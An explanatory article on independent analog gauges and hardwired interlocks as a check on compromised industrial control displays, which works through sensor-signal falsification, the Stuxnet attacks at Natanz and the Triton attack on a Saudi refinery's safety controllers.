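# Independent Analog Gauges and Hardwired Interlocks for Industrial Systems Whose Digital Readouts May Be Compromised

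## How a measurement reaches the control room, and where it can be falsified

Out-of-band instrumentation measures the state of an industrial process along a path that the plant's control software cannot alter. The simplest example is a pressure gauge screwed into a pipe, whose needle is moved directly by the pressure. Hardwired interlocks act on such measurements without any software. When the pressure passes a limit, a switch opens, a relay releases and a motor loses power. For most of their history, both served to catch broken equipment. Interest in them as a defence against corrupted software owes much to Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran while the operators' screens showed normal values.

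Most large plants now run from such screens. Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from office computing. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards agency, much of today's OT came from adding computing to existing physical systems. In rotating machines and engines, for instance, embedded digital controls replaced analog mechanical ones. The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, many with small staffs, and Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* explains that remote connections let one employee watch a distant pump or receive an alarm after hours. Intruders use the same connections. In a joint advisory published by IC3 (2026), the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime,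 and last updated on July 22, US agencies warn that Iranian-affiliated hackers have disrupted controllers in several sectors and manipulated the data on operators' displays.

### From the pipe to the controller

To measure the pressure in a water main, for example, a plant uses a sensing element, typically a thin diaphragm that bends under the pressure. The diaphragm sits inside an instrument called a transmitter, which turns the bending into a signal, most often an electric current in a two-wire loop that carries 4 milliamps (mA) at the bottom of the range and 20 mA at the top. The wires end at the input of a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and commands valves, motors and pumps many times a second. The PLC converts the current into a number and stores it in memory. The number then travels over the plant network to the operator display, known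 as HMI or SCADA software, to the alarm software, and to the historian, a database of past values.

A measurement can go wrong at the pipe. If dirt blocks the narrow tube leading to the diaphragm, or a maintenance worker leaves the tube's isolating valve shut, the transmitter accurately measures the pressure of trapped water instead of the pressure in the pipe. An attacker can also deceive a sensor physically. *NoiSense* (2017), a paper on detecting falsified sensor data, cites a case in which sound confused a drone's gyroscope and crashed the drone, but it also cites spoofing attacks that required the attacker to be within a few centimetres of the victim. Whatever the cause, the controller, the display and the stored history are all wrong, and so is any dial gauge connected to the same tube.

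A transmitter's vulnerability depends partly on its age. Older transmitters send only an analog current, and Industrial Cyber's *Intelligent Field Device (IFD) security*, an article by an engineer with more than forty years in the process industry, treats them as secure as long as strangers cannot physically reach them with a configuration tool. Newer "smart" transmitters mostly use HART, a protocol from the 1980s that adds a slow digital signal (1,200 bits per second) to the same 4 to 20 mA current. An engineer at a desk can use HART to read the instrument and change its settings, and so can an intruder who gains access to the engineer's software. The article says the intruder could shift the range so that it no longer matches the process, reverse it, or take the device out of service. A post on the trade site Control Global says an intruder could also change the damping, which controls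 how much the transmitter smooths out fast changes, and puts the number of HART devices in the field at more than 60 million. NIST notes that some instruments also accept settings over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, and advises owners to use a hardware write-protect where one exists.

Specialists disagree about how much this matters. Joe Weiss, one of the worried experts mentioned in the Industrial Cyber article, holds that a system cannot be secure while its field equipment is unsafe. The article itself argues that the controllers and the operators' network have more serious weaknesses that are easier to fix, and that an outside attacker has to cross those networks anyway to reach a transmitter. Neither side expects a quick repair. Encryption needs processing power and therefore electricity, and instruments in places with explosive vapours must run on very little of it. Control Global's *What does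 the lack of cybersecurity in Level 0 devices mean* quotes an engineer with 43 years on the vendor side who thinks meaningful built-in security for sensors in safety-critical uses is decades away. Both views support the same choice of where to install an independent gauge, since a gauge that shares neither the transmitter nor the controller exposes tampering with either.

### The scaling formula

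The controller turns the current back into a pressure with one line of arithmetic:

value = minimum + (current − 4) / 16 × span

Here the current is in milliamps, 16 is the width of the signal (20 minus 4), and the span is the top of the measuring range minus the bottom. A transmitter with a range of 0 to 10 bar that sends 12 mA gives 0 + (8/16) × 10 = 5 bar. The formula can also be used to find the current for a known measurement. An exercise in the textbook chapter *Relating 4 to 20 mA Signals to Instrument Variables* has a flow meter with a range of 0 to 350 gallons per minute and a flow of 204. That is 58.3 per cent of full flow, so the current is 4 + 0.583 × 16, or about 13.3 mA. Starting the signal at 4 mA instead of 0 makes a cut wire easy to detect. A cut wire carries no current, so the formula gives −2.5 bar for the pressure transmitter, which no operator would mistake for a real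 pressure.

The current carries no unit or range, so the controller has to store the range as a setting. Rockwell Automation's manual page *Scaling and the scaling equation* describes this setting as two numbers, the engineering values that correspond to the low and high signals. The default for a current input is 0 to 100 per cent. If a technician replaces an input module and forgets to enter 0 to 10 bar, the screen will show 50 when the pressure is 5 bar, an error that is easy to notice.

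Someone can falsify a reading by changing the controller's settings, even when the sensor, wiring and arithmetic are all sound. If the true pressure is 8 bar, a transmitter with a range of 0 to 10 bar correctly sends 4 + 0.8 × 16 = 16.8 mA. But if somebody has changed the top of the controller's range from 10 to 6.25 bar, the controller computes 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 bar. The display can no longer go above 6.25 bar within the normal 4–20 mA signal, so an alarm set at 7 bar will not sound at any pressure the transmitter can measure.

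If the controller also regulates the pressure, the false reading causes real overpressure. With a target of 5 bar, the controller runs the pump harder until its computed value returns to 5, when the true pressure is 8 bar. An alert operator could notice the change only as it happens, when the display drops from 5 to about 3.1 bar and then climbs back as the pump catches up.

Other changes produce the same screen. The true pressure is 8 bar throughout the table, and the diaphragm in the widened-range case can measure up to 16 bar.

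| What somebody changed | Current in the loop | Value on the display |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.8 mA | 8 bar |
| Controller's range, from 0–10 to 0–6.25 bar | 16.8 mA | 5 bar |
| Transmitter's range, from 0–10 to 0–16 bar | 12 mA | 5 bar |
| Transmitter's range, reversed to 10–0 bar | 7.2 mA | 2 bar |
| Number in the controller's memory, overwritten with 5 | 16.8 mA | 5 bar |

A technician who suspects the display and puts a current meter in the loop will catch the altered controller range and the overwritten memory, because 16.8 mA does not correspond to 5 bar. With the widened transmitter range, the meter reads 12 mA, which matches the display, so the technician wrongly concludes that the display is correct. A dial gauge with its own connection to the pipe reads 8 bar in every row.

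### From the controller's memory to the screen

Anyone who can change a controller's program can change the measurements in its memory. *On Ladder Logic Bombs in Industrial Control Systems* (2017) describes a proof of concept against the controllers of a water treatment plant. The experimenters inserted a small piece of logic that added four to each real sensor value and stored the result under the same tag, the name programs use to find a value in memory. The logic stayed idle until a particular sequence of conditions had occurred. The plant's program already called many subroutines, and the experimenters noted that an attacker could hide one more among them. Adding a constant is crude, but it affects everything that reads the tag afterwards, including the control logic, the display and the alarms, because the raised value has overwritten the true one.

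An intruder can also leave the controller's copy of the measurement unchanged and falsify only what the operators see. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists this under *Manipulation of View* (2020) and warns that the process may meanwhile be in a very different state from the reported one. Many OT protocols have no authentication at any level, NIST writes, so an adversary can modify values, impersonate a device, or replay data, feeding recorded normal values to a display in place of live ones. According to Industrial Cyber, many systems also check a person's authority where that person enters a command or setting, and no device further along the path checks it again.

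Ordinary faults do similar harm at this stage. In June 1999 a gasoline pipeline failed at Bellingham, Washington. According to NIST's summary, the SCADA system performed so poorly immediately before and during the accident that staff could not see and react to the abnormal operation as it developed. About 237,000 gallons leaked and caught fire, and three people died. Like a forged display, a slow or frozen one is dangerous because it can hide the current state of the process. A control centre may collect values from a remote site only every 5 or 60 seconds, and the last value received can stay on the screen.

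An alarm depends on its limit as well as the measured value. A pressure of 8 bar that should trigger an alarm will not do so if the reading is falsified to below the limit, or if somebody has raised the limit to 9 bar. Operators are sometimes wrong about where these limits are kept. According to Industrial Cyber, engineers in many plants set them in an application whose user interface sits in the corporate network or the buffer zone next to it, and that application can overwrite the limits in the controllers. Safety engineers often count these alarms as a layer of protection when they calculate whether a plant is safe enough. NIST also describes an adversary flooding operators with false alarms to draw them away from the real problem.

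The historian stores whatever readings it receives, so an engineer who doubts the 5 bar on the display and calls up last week's trend is checking the display against data from the same source. Anomaly detection software that uses this data has the same weakness. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) bases its threat model on this weakness. An attacker with access to a remote substation installs malware in its PLC, sends damaging commands, and falsifies the readings sent to the control centre so that the anomaly detector there finds nothing unusual.

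A blank screen is safer than a falsified reading in one respect, because it shows operators that something is wrong, while a steady, plausible reading of 5 bar gives them no reason to leave the control room. MITRE ATT&CK has a separate entry, *Loss of View* (2020), for attacks that remove operators' view of the process and force people to intervene on site. Over two days in late July 2026, intruders targeted the controllers of 30 or more town water systems in Minnesota. The utilities knew something was wrong, and Homeland Security Newswire reports that they shut down the control computers and sent staff out to run the equipment by hand.

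### Measurements that bypass the chain

The remedy is a second reading that an attacker on the first path cannot reach. The MITRE ATT&CK entry on unauthorized reporting messages lists comparing a field device's reports with an independent source as one way to detect false reports.

An *out-of-band measurement* travels from sensor to reader without using any part of the control system it is meant to check. A *local gauge* is an instrument that people read where it is installed, such as a dial that the pressure moves directly. A *hardwired interlock* is a protective action, such as cutting power to a motor, that switches and relays trigger without software. A *safety instrumented system* is a set of separate sensors, logic and valves that brings a plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold.

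Safety instrumented systems are the hardest of these to classify. Designers used to keep them physically and logically separate from the control system, according to NIST, but some modern ones exchange data with it. Their logic is also usually programmable, and the Triton malware attacked it in 2017. According to Industrial Cyber, some owners put control and safety equipment in different rooms thirty years ago; now operators can override safety functions from their ordinary console, and the two systems sometimes share instruments. In one common arrangement, the plant trips when two of three transmitters agree, and one of the three belongs to the control system. This works well against random breakdowns, but if an intruder holds the control transmitter at a normal value, both remaining transmitters must work for the plant to trip, so an ordinary failure of either one blocks the trip.

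None of these definitions depends on whether an instrument is analog. "Analog" describes how a signal represents a quantity, as a continuously varying current or a moving needle, while "independent" describes the path the measurement takes. The 0 to 10 bar transmitter is an analog device, yet every false reading in the table above came through it or from the controller behind it. A digital logger with its own sensor, battery and display can be out-of-band even though it runs on software. Its owner has to keep it out-of-band, and disabling its wireless function is a weak guarantee. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory that works on the security of industrial systems, notes in its training slides that turning off a feature does not remove it.

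Four tests separate an independent measurement from one that merely looks independent.

1. Its own sensing point: the instrument meets the process at a separate connection, so that one blocked tube or closed valve cannot falsify both readings.
2. Its own power and wiring: a fault in the control system's supply or cables leaves it working.
3. No shared software: it has no program, configuration tool or network in common with the control system, and nobody services both from the same laptop.
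4. A reader or trip that does not pass through the controller: a person reads the instrument directly, or its switch acts directly on the equipment.

Security devices can also fail these tests. *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (2026) proposes authenticating sensor readings with a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing variations. The design requires no change to the plant's architecture, but the circuit gets the sensor's voltages from the PLC's input register, so its evidence about the pipe passes through the controller. A second transmitter wired to another input on the same PLC has its own sensing point but fails because the same PLC reads it. A dial gauge that staff watch through a camera also fails if the picture reaches them over the control network.

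## Stuxnet at Natanz: why the screens looked normal

The uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in Iran, had many more instruments than the European plants its design was derived from. Every centrifuge had a vibration sensor, and every group of centrifuges had a pressure sensor. Nearly all of the sensors' signals passed through programmable controllers. Stuxnet, which the US and Israeli governments reportedly developed to sabotage Iran's nuclear work, contained code to take over controllers of the same types.

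Stuxnet contained two attacks, each on a separate control system. One raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges, and the other changed their speed. Press accounts usually treat them as one. But each attack kept the screens normal in a different way, and an instrument that would have exposed one could have shown nothing unusual during the other.

Most public knowledge of the attacks comes from people who reverse-engineered the program. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the security consultant Ralph Langner, combines analysis of the code with a frame-by-frame study of Iranian television footage from inside the plant. Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of the antivirus company Symantec published the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). These analyses establish what the code would do on a controller with the right equipment attached, but they cannot establish how many controllers at Natanz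 ever ran it. Langner concedes that no information on this is available.

### Cascades, valves and drives

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas inside a tall, thin cylinder called a rotor. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, so the machine can draw off one stream slightly richer in uranium-235, the isotope needed for reactors and bombs, and another slightly poorer in it. One machine separates very little, so plants connect many into a cascade. At Natanz, a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Gas entered at stage 10, which had 24 machines. Enriched gas moved towards one end and depleted gas towards the other through progressively smaller stages, with two machines in the last stage at the enriched end and four at the depleted end.

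Iran's centrifuge, the IR-1, copies a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. Its aluminium rotor turns at about 63,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) in gas at near-vacuum pressure. Raising the speed or the gas pressure presses the gas harder against the rotor wall, which is already near the limit of its strength. If the pressure rises far enough, the gas turns solid.

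Because the centrifuges broke so often, Iran built a protection system that let a cascade keep running while individual machines failed. Each centrifuge had three fast-acting valves on its gas pipes, which the system closed to isolate the machine when vibration warned of a failing rotor. According to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), an analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, which follows Iran's nuclear programme, the valves must close within milliseconds. A crashing rotor releases a pulse of hot gas that can otherwise travel down the cascade and break more machines.

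Isolating several centrifuges in a stage by closing their valves raises the pressure in that stage. Iran's engineers therefore gave each stage an exhaust valve into the dump system, the pipes and tanks that normally empty a cascade only in an emergency. A small dedicated pressure controller monitored each stage and opened its exhaust valve when the pressure passed a set limit. One large PLC, a Siemens S7-417, supervised the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.

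Separate equipment turned the rotors. Each centrifuge had its own motor, and a programmable power supply called a frequency converter set the motor's speed through the frequency of the current. A frequency of 1,050 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) corresponds to 63,000 rpm. A smaller PLC, the S7-315, sent the speed settings to all 164 converters in a cascade. The IR-1 runs above several critical speeds, at which its rotor vibrates strongly. The rotor can break each time it speeds up or slows down through one of them.

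### The overpressure attack

In 2007 somebody submitted a file to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. No antivirus company understood it at the time. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013) identified it as the oldest known version of Stuxnet and described its attack on the S7-417, the protection system's controller.

For about 30 days the code only monitored the plant, until the cascades had been running steadily and the valves had stayed still. It then recorded the values from the plant's instruments once a second for 21 seconds and fed the recording in a loop to the plant's own control program, the operator displays and the software alarms. The control program kept running and calculated its usual responses from the recorded values, but its commands no longer reached the valves. According to Symantec's short summary of the work, the code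 also blocked changes to the valves, so an operator could not have moved one from the control room.

While the recording played, the code closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade it attacked. It closed off every machine in the two stages at each end and none in stage 10, where gas enters. Gas kept flowing in and had no way out, so the pressure in the remaining machines climbed. McDonald and colleagues found that the code waited until the pressure near the feed reached five times its normal value or about two hours had passed. It then opened most of another set of valves, which probably emptied the cascade into the dump tanks. It continued the false readings for several more minutes, then returned to waiting.

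The exhaust valves should have stopped the rise in pressure. The small controllers that operated them took readings directly from their own sensors, so a recording inside the large PLC would not have affected them. Langner infers that the code rewrote the calibration in these controllers, the stored correction that converts a sensor's signal into a pressure. With a suitable false calibration, a controller converts any signal into a normal pressure and never opens its valve, much like the controller with the altered range in the earlier example of the pipe at 8 bar. Sensors on the feed and outlet pipes also needed false calibrations, because true readings there would have shut off the feed and set off an alarm. Langner calls the recalibration an assumption and says some uncertainty remains, since direct commands to keep the valves shut could have had the same result. McDonald and colleagues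 describe a simpler method, in which the code stored a normal pressure and a low pressure from the end of a cascade and replayed them.

The analysts also disagreed about the attackers' purpose. McDonald and colleagues expected the pressure target, five times normal, to cause serious damage, possibly with gas turning solid inside the machines. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated the normal pressure at the rotor wall at 20 to 30 torr, or 27 to 40 millibar. Five times that is 133 to 200 millibar. The Institute estimated that the gas condenses at about 173 millibar, while Langner puts the figure at about 100 millibar at room temperature. Yet Langner thinks the attackers were trying to avoid a mass failure, because solid gas would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once and Iranian engineers would then have found the cause easily. He takes the code's close monitoring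 of pressure and machine status as a sign that the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so that they would break early, perhaps weeks after a run. Both readings fit the code, because five times normal pressure could be either a target or an upper limit.

### The rotor-speed attack

A later, much simpler version dates from 2009, and antivirus researchers discovered it in 2010. It attacked the drives and left the protection system alone. According to the dossier, after about 13 days of normal running, the code raised the converters' frequency to 1,410 Hz, or 84,600 rpm, for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it commanded the rotors to slow to 2 Hz, or 120 rpm, and then return to their normal speed, over 50 minutes. The two kinds of run then alternated, about 27 days apart.

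Because rotors have inertia, the converters may not have reached either target frequency. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) calculated that the rotor wall moves at 443 metres per second at 1,410 Hz, while the aluminium tube can withstand 440 to 450. They warned that the 15 minutes might end before the rotor reached that speed, and that in the slow run the frequency might fall by less than 200 Hz before the command to speed up arrived. Langner also thinks many machines survived the fast run, because otherwise the attackers would have had no reason to follow it with a slow one.

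The fast and slow runs did not need the looped recording. According to Langner, the code suspended the plant's legitimate program on the S7-315 during these attacks. That program refreshed the values in the controller's memory, so any display of rotor speed would have kept showing the last value from before the attack. Because rotor speed never changes in normal operation, a frozen reading would have looked normal. A frozen gas pressure would have looked odd, since pressure drifts all the time, and this may explain why only the overpressure attack came with a recording. Langner adds that the recording method would not have worked on the smaller S7-315 anyway.

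In January 2011 the New York Times reported that Stuxnet sent centrifuges spinning out of control while it played normal readings back to the operators, "like a pre-recorded security tape in a bank heist", according to passages reproduced in Globes' *NY Times* and The Hindu's *Israeli desert complex crucial to undermining Iran's nuclear ascent*. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. Stuxnet replayed recorded readings during its overpressure attack, whereas the wild spinning was part of its rotor-speed attack.

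Symantec's analysts had, however, reported something like the combination described in the press. According to the dossier, Stuxnet recorded the converters' earlier frequencies and played them back to WinCC, Siemens's display software, through altered files on the Windows computer. Langner and Symantec agree that the plant's program was paused during a run and that a display would have shown a normal speed, but they disagree about where the false number came from. An engineer who distrusted the display and connected a clean laptop to the controller might have seen the true speed if the Windows computer was falsifying it, but would have seen the old value if the controller had stopped refreshing its memory. It is also unclear whether Natanz displayed rotor speeds at all. Langner found no WinCC screen in any footage of the control rooms, though he allows that the centrifuge hall may have had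 panels.

The discovery of version 0.5 ended another dispute, about the code that targeted the S7-417 controller. The later version still contained that code, but in February 2011 the dossier described it as unfinished and never run, with a vital block of data missing. The Langner Group (2011), Langner's firm, doubted that anyone had disabled it deliberately and said that nobody could tell whether it had run at Natanz. The 2007 file of version 0.5 contained the missing part. Symantec's analysts then agreed that the overpressure attack had once been complete, and Langner wrote in 2013 that the later version no longer executed it.

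The protection system therefore probably kept working during the rotor-speed attack. If a rotor cracked, the S7-417 would have isolated it and the exhaust valves would have relieved the pressure as usual. Symantec's analysts told Albright and colleagues that they had found no code to stop the plant from dumping its gas. Symantec's dossier does raise the concern that if the suspended program on the smaller controller contained an orderly shutdown for the drives, operators who noticed the trouble could not have used it.

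### What the attacks destroyed

The best evidence of damage comes from the quarterly reports on Natanz by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. In November 2009 Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed, the most up to that point. By February 2010 it had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one module, and Albright and colleagues concluded from the reports that it had removed and replaced about 1,000 machines. Warrick reported in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* that the inspectors' cameras recorded workers hauling away crates of broken equipment, and that Iran dismantled more than 10 per cent of about 9,000 centrifuges within six months.

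These counts show that centrifuges were removed, but not why. Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation and listed others, such as a batch of badly made or badly assembled machines. They could not confirm that Natanz used the Finnish and Iranian brands of converter that the code looked for before it attacked. The module's trouble had also started earlier, as the number of cascades enriching uranium fell from 12 in June 2009 to 6 in November. The earliest copies of the rotor-speed version date from June 2009, so Stuxnet may or may not have started this decline. The Langner Group said in 2011 that nobody outside could tell whether the objects on the cameras were damaged centrifuges or oversized soda cans.

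Some witnesses' accounts conflict with the counts. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. On the American side, *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) relied on participants in the secret programme. According to an excerpt reprinted by the International Business Times, an attack a few weeks after Stuxnet became publicly known temporarily put nearly 1,000 of 5,000 spinning centrifuges out of action. That would be the summer of 2010, about half a year after the removals in the IAEA's reports. The IAEA's reports and Sanger's article both give a figure of about 1,000 machines, but compare it with different totals. It is a fifth of the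 machines spinning and about a ninth of those installed, which may be why some articles state that Stuxnet destroyed a fifth of Iran's centrifuges.

The effect on uranium production was smaller still. Output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010. Ynetnews' *'Iran recovered quickly from cyber attack'* reports a European diplomat's claim that the managers were determined to keep any fall in production out of the IAEA's reports. In a draft quoted by the Daily Alert (2011), Albright's institute concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium. Langner estimates the setback at two years.

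Evidence of damage from the overpressure attack is weaker. The Institute calculated that the attack could have destroyed up to about 18 per cent of the machines in a cascade if those in the feed stage survived. It noted that Natanz had lost up to 20 per cent in its first phase, but that incompetent operation could have produced the same figure. The fall in output per machine in late 2008 and early 2009 could also have had either cause. McDonald and colleagues do not know whether the attack worked.

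### An innocent explanation, and the signs off the screen

Centrifuges at Natanz broke often. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that failures could reach 10 per cent a year, and PBS (2011) reported an estimate that about 2,000 machines had broken since 2007. At 10 per cent, a cascade of 164 loses about 16 machines a year, or about one every three weeks. Iran often ran its machines at about 1,007 Hz, below their nominal 1,064 Hz, to reduce breakage. The protection system's screen showed a green dot for each running centrifuge and a grey dot for each isolated one. An official press photograph from 2008 shows two grey dots on a cascade that was working normally.

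A rotor that the attack had kept under excess pressure for two hours, and that broke the following week, looked like any other broken rotor. Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into disguising the attack. He thinks the attackers wanted Iran's engineers to doubt their own competence. He points out that destroying every machine at once would have achieved little, since Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock in the summer of 2010.

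Some signs still reached people by a path that Stuxnet did not control, including the broken centrifuges themselves. The number of failures was suspicious only when compared with the usual rate, and a cluster of failures on one day was more informative than the yearly total. Langner writes that a rotor-speed run would have left operators wondering why so many centrifuges had broken at once, though a bad batch could also explain that.

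Sound was another sign of the attack that did not depend on the screens. Langner thinks that experienced staff in the hall would have heard 164 or more centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets. The change was louder because the code ran the attack at the same time on all the controllers that one Windows computer supervised.

Weighing the uranium offered a slow check on the overpressure attack. A cascade normally takes in about ten times as much material as it delivers as product. The Institute found that Natanz used more than that during most of 2007 and again from late 2008, which would fit gas going into the dump tanks. The IAEA knew that several tonnes of enriched uranium had ended up there. Weighing is an out-of-band measurement because it does not depend on pressure sensors or valves, but it takes weeks to give a result, and ordinary breakdowns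 also sent gas into the dump tanks.

### Bochman's vibration sensors, and three other instruments

In *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due*, the journalist Buntz (2018) asked Andrew Bochman, a grid strategist at Idaho National Laboratory, whether hardwired vibration sensors without software could have at least partially thwarted Stuxnet. Bochman replied, "Your intuition is right on." He had just published a magazine article recommending analog devices as a backstop for a company's most critical equipment, which is part of the laboratory's method of starting from the worst consequences. Buntz describes an analog vibration sensor that triggers a defence when a machine receives instructions to destroy itself. Neither man reported a test or a calculation, so the claim can be judged only against the published accounts of the plant.

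Natanz already had vibration sensors. The Institute describes an accelerometer on each centrifuge that sent a shut-off signal to the computer monitoring system when the vibration grew dangerous. The isolation valves that responded to this signal were connected through a data network to the S7-417, the controller that the overpressure attack took over. Langner thinks the attack code most likely read the same vibration sensors to decide when to stop. The code probably used their readings to judge how close the rotors were to breaking.

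The table assumes that each device passes the four tests of independence given earlier.

| Independent device | Overpressure attack | Rotor-speed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure gauge on the stage pipes | Shows it during the run, within two hours | Little or nothing |
| Hardwired overspeed trip | Nothing | Acts within minutes in the fast run, never in the slow run |
| Vibration trip | Uncertain, perhaps only when a rotor fails | Acts when a rotor shakes, as the plant's own system probably did |
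| Listener in the hall | Little or nothing | Hears it within minutes, if anyone is there |

During the overpressure attack, a local pressure gauge would have contradicted the screens most clearly. It would have shown several times the normal pressure while the display stayed at its usual value, and fragile rotors could not explain why two readings of the same pipe disagreed. The gauge would have had to be one made for near-vacuum, because an ordinary dial gauge measures against the surrounding air and would barely move at these pressures.

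The pressure controllers had their own small displays, which looked like independent gauges and showed the pressure and its limit in figures. If Langner is right about the false calibration, those displays also showed normal pressure, because the controller converted the signal before displaying it. If the code instead commanded the valves directly, the displays showed the true pressure, and anyone walking past during a run could have read it. The published evidence does not settle which happened.

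The more often somebody read a separate gauge, the sooner it would have revealed the attack. Each run of the attack lasted about two hours, so a reading once every eight-hour shift had at best one chance in four of falling within it. At that rate, the chance of having caught at least one run would have passed four in five only after six runs, which would have taken at least half a year because runs were a month or more apart. A simple pressure switch connected to a bell would have caught the first run. Placement also mattered, because the code selected only the six cascades in a module of 18 that best matched its criteria. A gauge on any of the other 12 would have read normal throughout, and a gauge on an isolated centrifuge would have measured only the gas trapped inside it.

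During the rotor-speed attack, the same gauge would have shown very little, because the exhaust valves were working and would have relieved any pressure that broken machines caused.

**A hardwired overspeed trip** measures the rotor's speed, or the frequency in the motor cable, with its own pickup and acts through a relay. Set 5 per cent above the nominal 1,064 Hz, it would act at 1,117 Hz, far below the speed at which the tube fails. If the fast run drove the rotors evenly up to 1,410 Hz over the full 15 minutes, they would cross the trip limit after a little over two minutes, or about four minutes if they started from the 1,007 Hz that Iran often used. The converters had their own warning and safety functions, but according to Albright and colleagues Stuxnet sent commands to switch these off.

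The overspeed trip would have missed the slow run because the rotors never exceeded their normal speed during it. An underspeed alarm would cover that case, but one set 5 per cent below nominal, at 1,011 Hz, would have sounded constantly at a plant running at 1,007 Hz. One controller commanded all 164 drives in a cascade, so fitting these devices to a few drives could have provided a check on the rest.

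A useful trip would have dumped the gas through valves with their own wiring before cutting the power. A rotor that slows down with gas still inside can lose its balance and crash, and it has to pass through its critical speeds on the way down. Even a trip that only sounded an alarm would have helped, because the fast runs recurred about every 54 days, and operators who understood the first one could have prevented the others.

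The independent vibration trip that Bochman proposes would help least against the rotor-speed attack, where it seems most needed. By Langner's account, the plant's existing vibration protection still worked during that attack, because the attack did not touch the S7-417. That protection isolated shaking machines, but about 1,000 centrifuges may still have been lost. A second set of sensors doing the same job could have acted only once a rotor was already shaking, when the damage might already have been done.

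In the overpressure attack, the attackers controlled the existing protection, so an independent vibration trip had more to contribute. But if Langner is right about the attackers' intention, they meant to strain the rotors without breaking them during the run, and the vibration might have stayed below the limit until a rotor failed days later. The trip could also have made matters worse. If it had closed the isolation valves of a shaking centrifuge, as the plant's own system did, the same gas would have been forced into even fewer machines. To help, it would have had to shut off the feed or open the dump line. The plant would also have needed a sensor on each of the 2,952 machines in a module, since nobody can predict which rotor will break. Bochman's answer holds with the qualification in Buntz's question, "at least partially". A pressure switch and a speed relay would each have given earlier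 warning of one attack, with far fewer devices.

**A listener in the hall** needs no equipment. If the pitch of the machines' whine follows rotor speed, a rise from 1,064 to 1,410 Hz is nearly five semitones, about the interval between the first two notes of "Here Comes the Bride". A fall of 200 Hz, the largest that Albright and colleagues thought the slow run might achieve, is between three and four semitones. Either change would be obvious to a person used to a steady note, even with other cascades humming nearby. In the overpressure attack the rotors kept their speed, and the only sound might have been 330 valves closing in each cascade. The listener would also have to be in the hall during the speed changes, which lasted 15 minutes in one month and 50 in the next, without the protective headset that staff wore there.

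## Triton, 2017: an attack on a programmable safety system

Twice in the summer of 2017, safety controllers shut down a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia although nothing was wrong with the process. Intruders had loaded malware called Triton, also known as Trisis or HatMan, into the controllers. Stuxnet had earlier corrupted a protection system that Iran's engineers built mainly to keep fragile centrifuges running, whereas the refinery had a full safety instrumented system, built to stop the plant. According to Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, a MITRE report, no earlier publicly known malware had targeted a safety instrumented system.

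No company had identified itself as the victim at the time of the reporting. Hart Energy reported that the British government said the refinery was in Saudi Arabia, and that earlier accounts had identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea coast.

### The controllers and their key

The refinery used Triconex Tricon controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric. A Tricon is a kind of PLC that monitors the plant but does not control it in normal operation. It compares pressures, temperatures and other signals with fixed limits, and it supplies the current that holds the shutdown valves in their running position. To trip the plant, it cuts the current, and springs move the valves to their safe position. A power failure or a broken wire has the same effect. As a result, many equipment faults stop the plant instead of leaving it unprotected.

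Three processors in the Tricon run the same program in parallel and compare results. If one processor's result differs, the controller uses the result the other two share, and the plant keeps running while a technician replaces the faulty part.

Engineers write the trip logic on a computer called an engineering workstation and send it to the controller over a network. The controller accepts a new program only when a physical key on it is turned from RUN to PROGRAM. Schneider's instructions were to use PROGRAM only while making changes. At the refinery, somebody had left the key at PROGRAM on some controllers. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, a summary of the later US criminal case, notes that it is unclear how many.

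### Two shutdowns

US prosecutors say the intruders entered the company's office network in May 2017. Jeffries and colleagues cite an earlier date from Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, of at least a year before the intruders reached the safety system. The intruders moved from the office network through the historian to an engineering workstation in the control system that was also connected to the safety controllers.

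In June 2017 the attackers put an early version of Triton on a controller that handled sulfur recovery and burner management. Within minutes the controller's internal checks found a fault and shut the refinery down. The people who supported the safety system did not recognise the failure as an attack, and the plant restarted with the attackers still in its network.

In August the intruders loaded a version of the malware tailored to the controller's exact model onto a second controller, whose key was also set to PROGRAM. Within hours it had copied itself to others. Dark Reading reported that the US Treasury counted six infected emergency-shutdown controllers. Two of them went into a failed safe state and stopped the plant again, according to Schneider's account in Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*. MITRE's *Triton Safety Instrumented System Attack* reports that operations paused for more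 than a week. The owner called in cybersecurity specialists only after the repeated failures, and they found the intruders.

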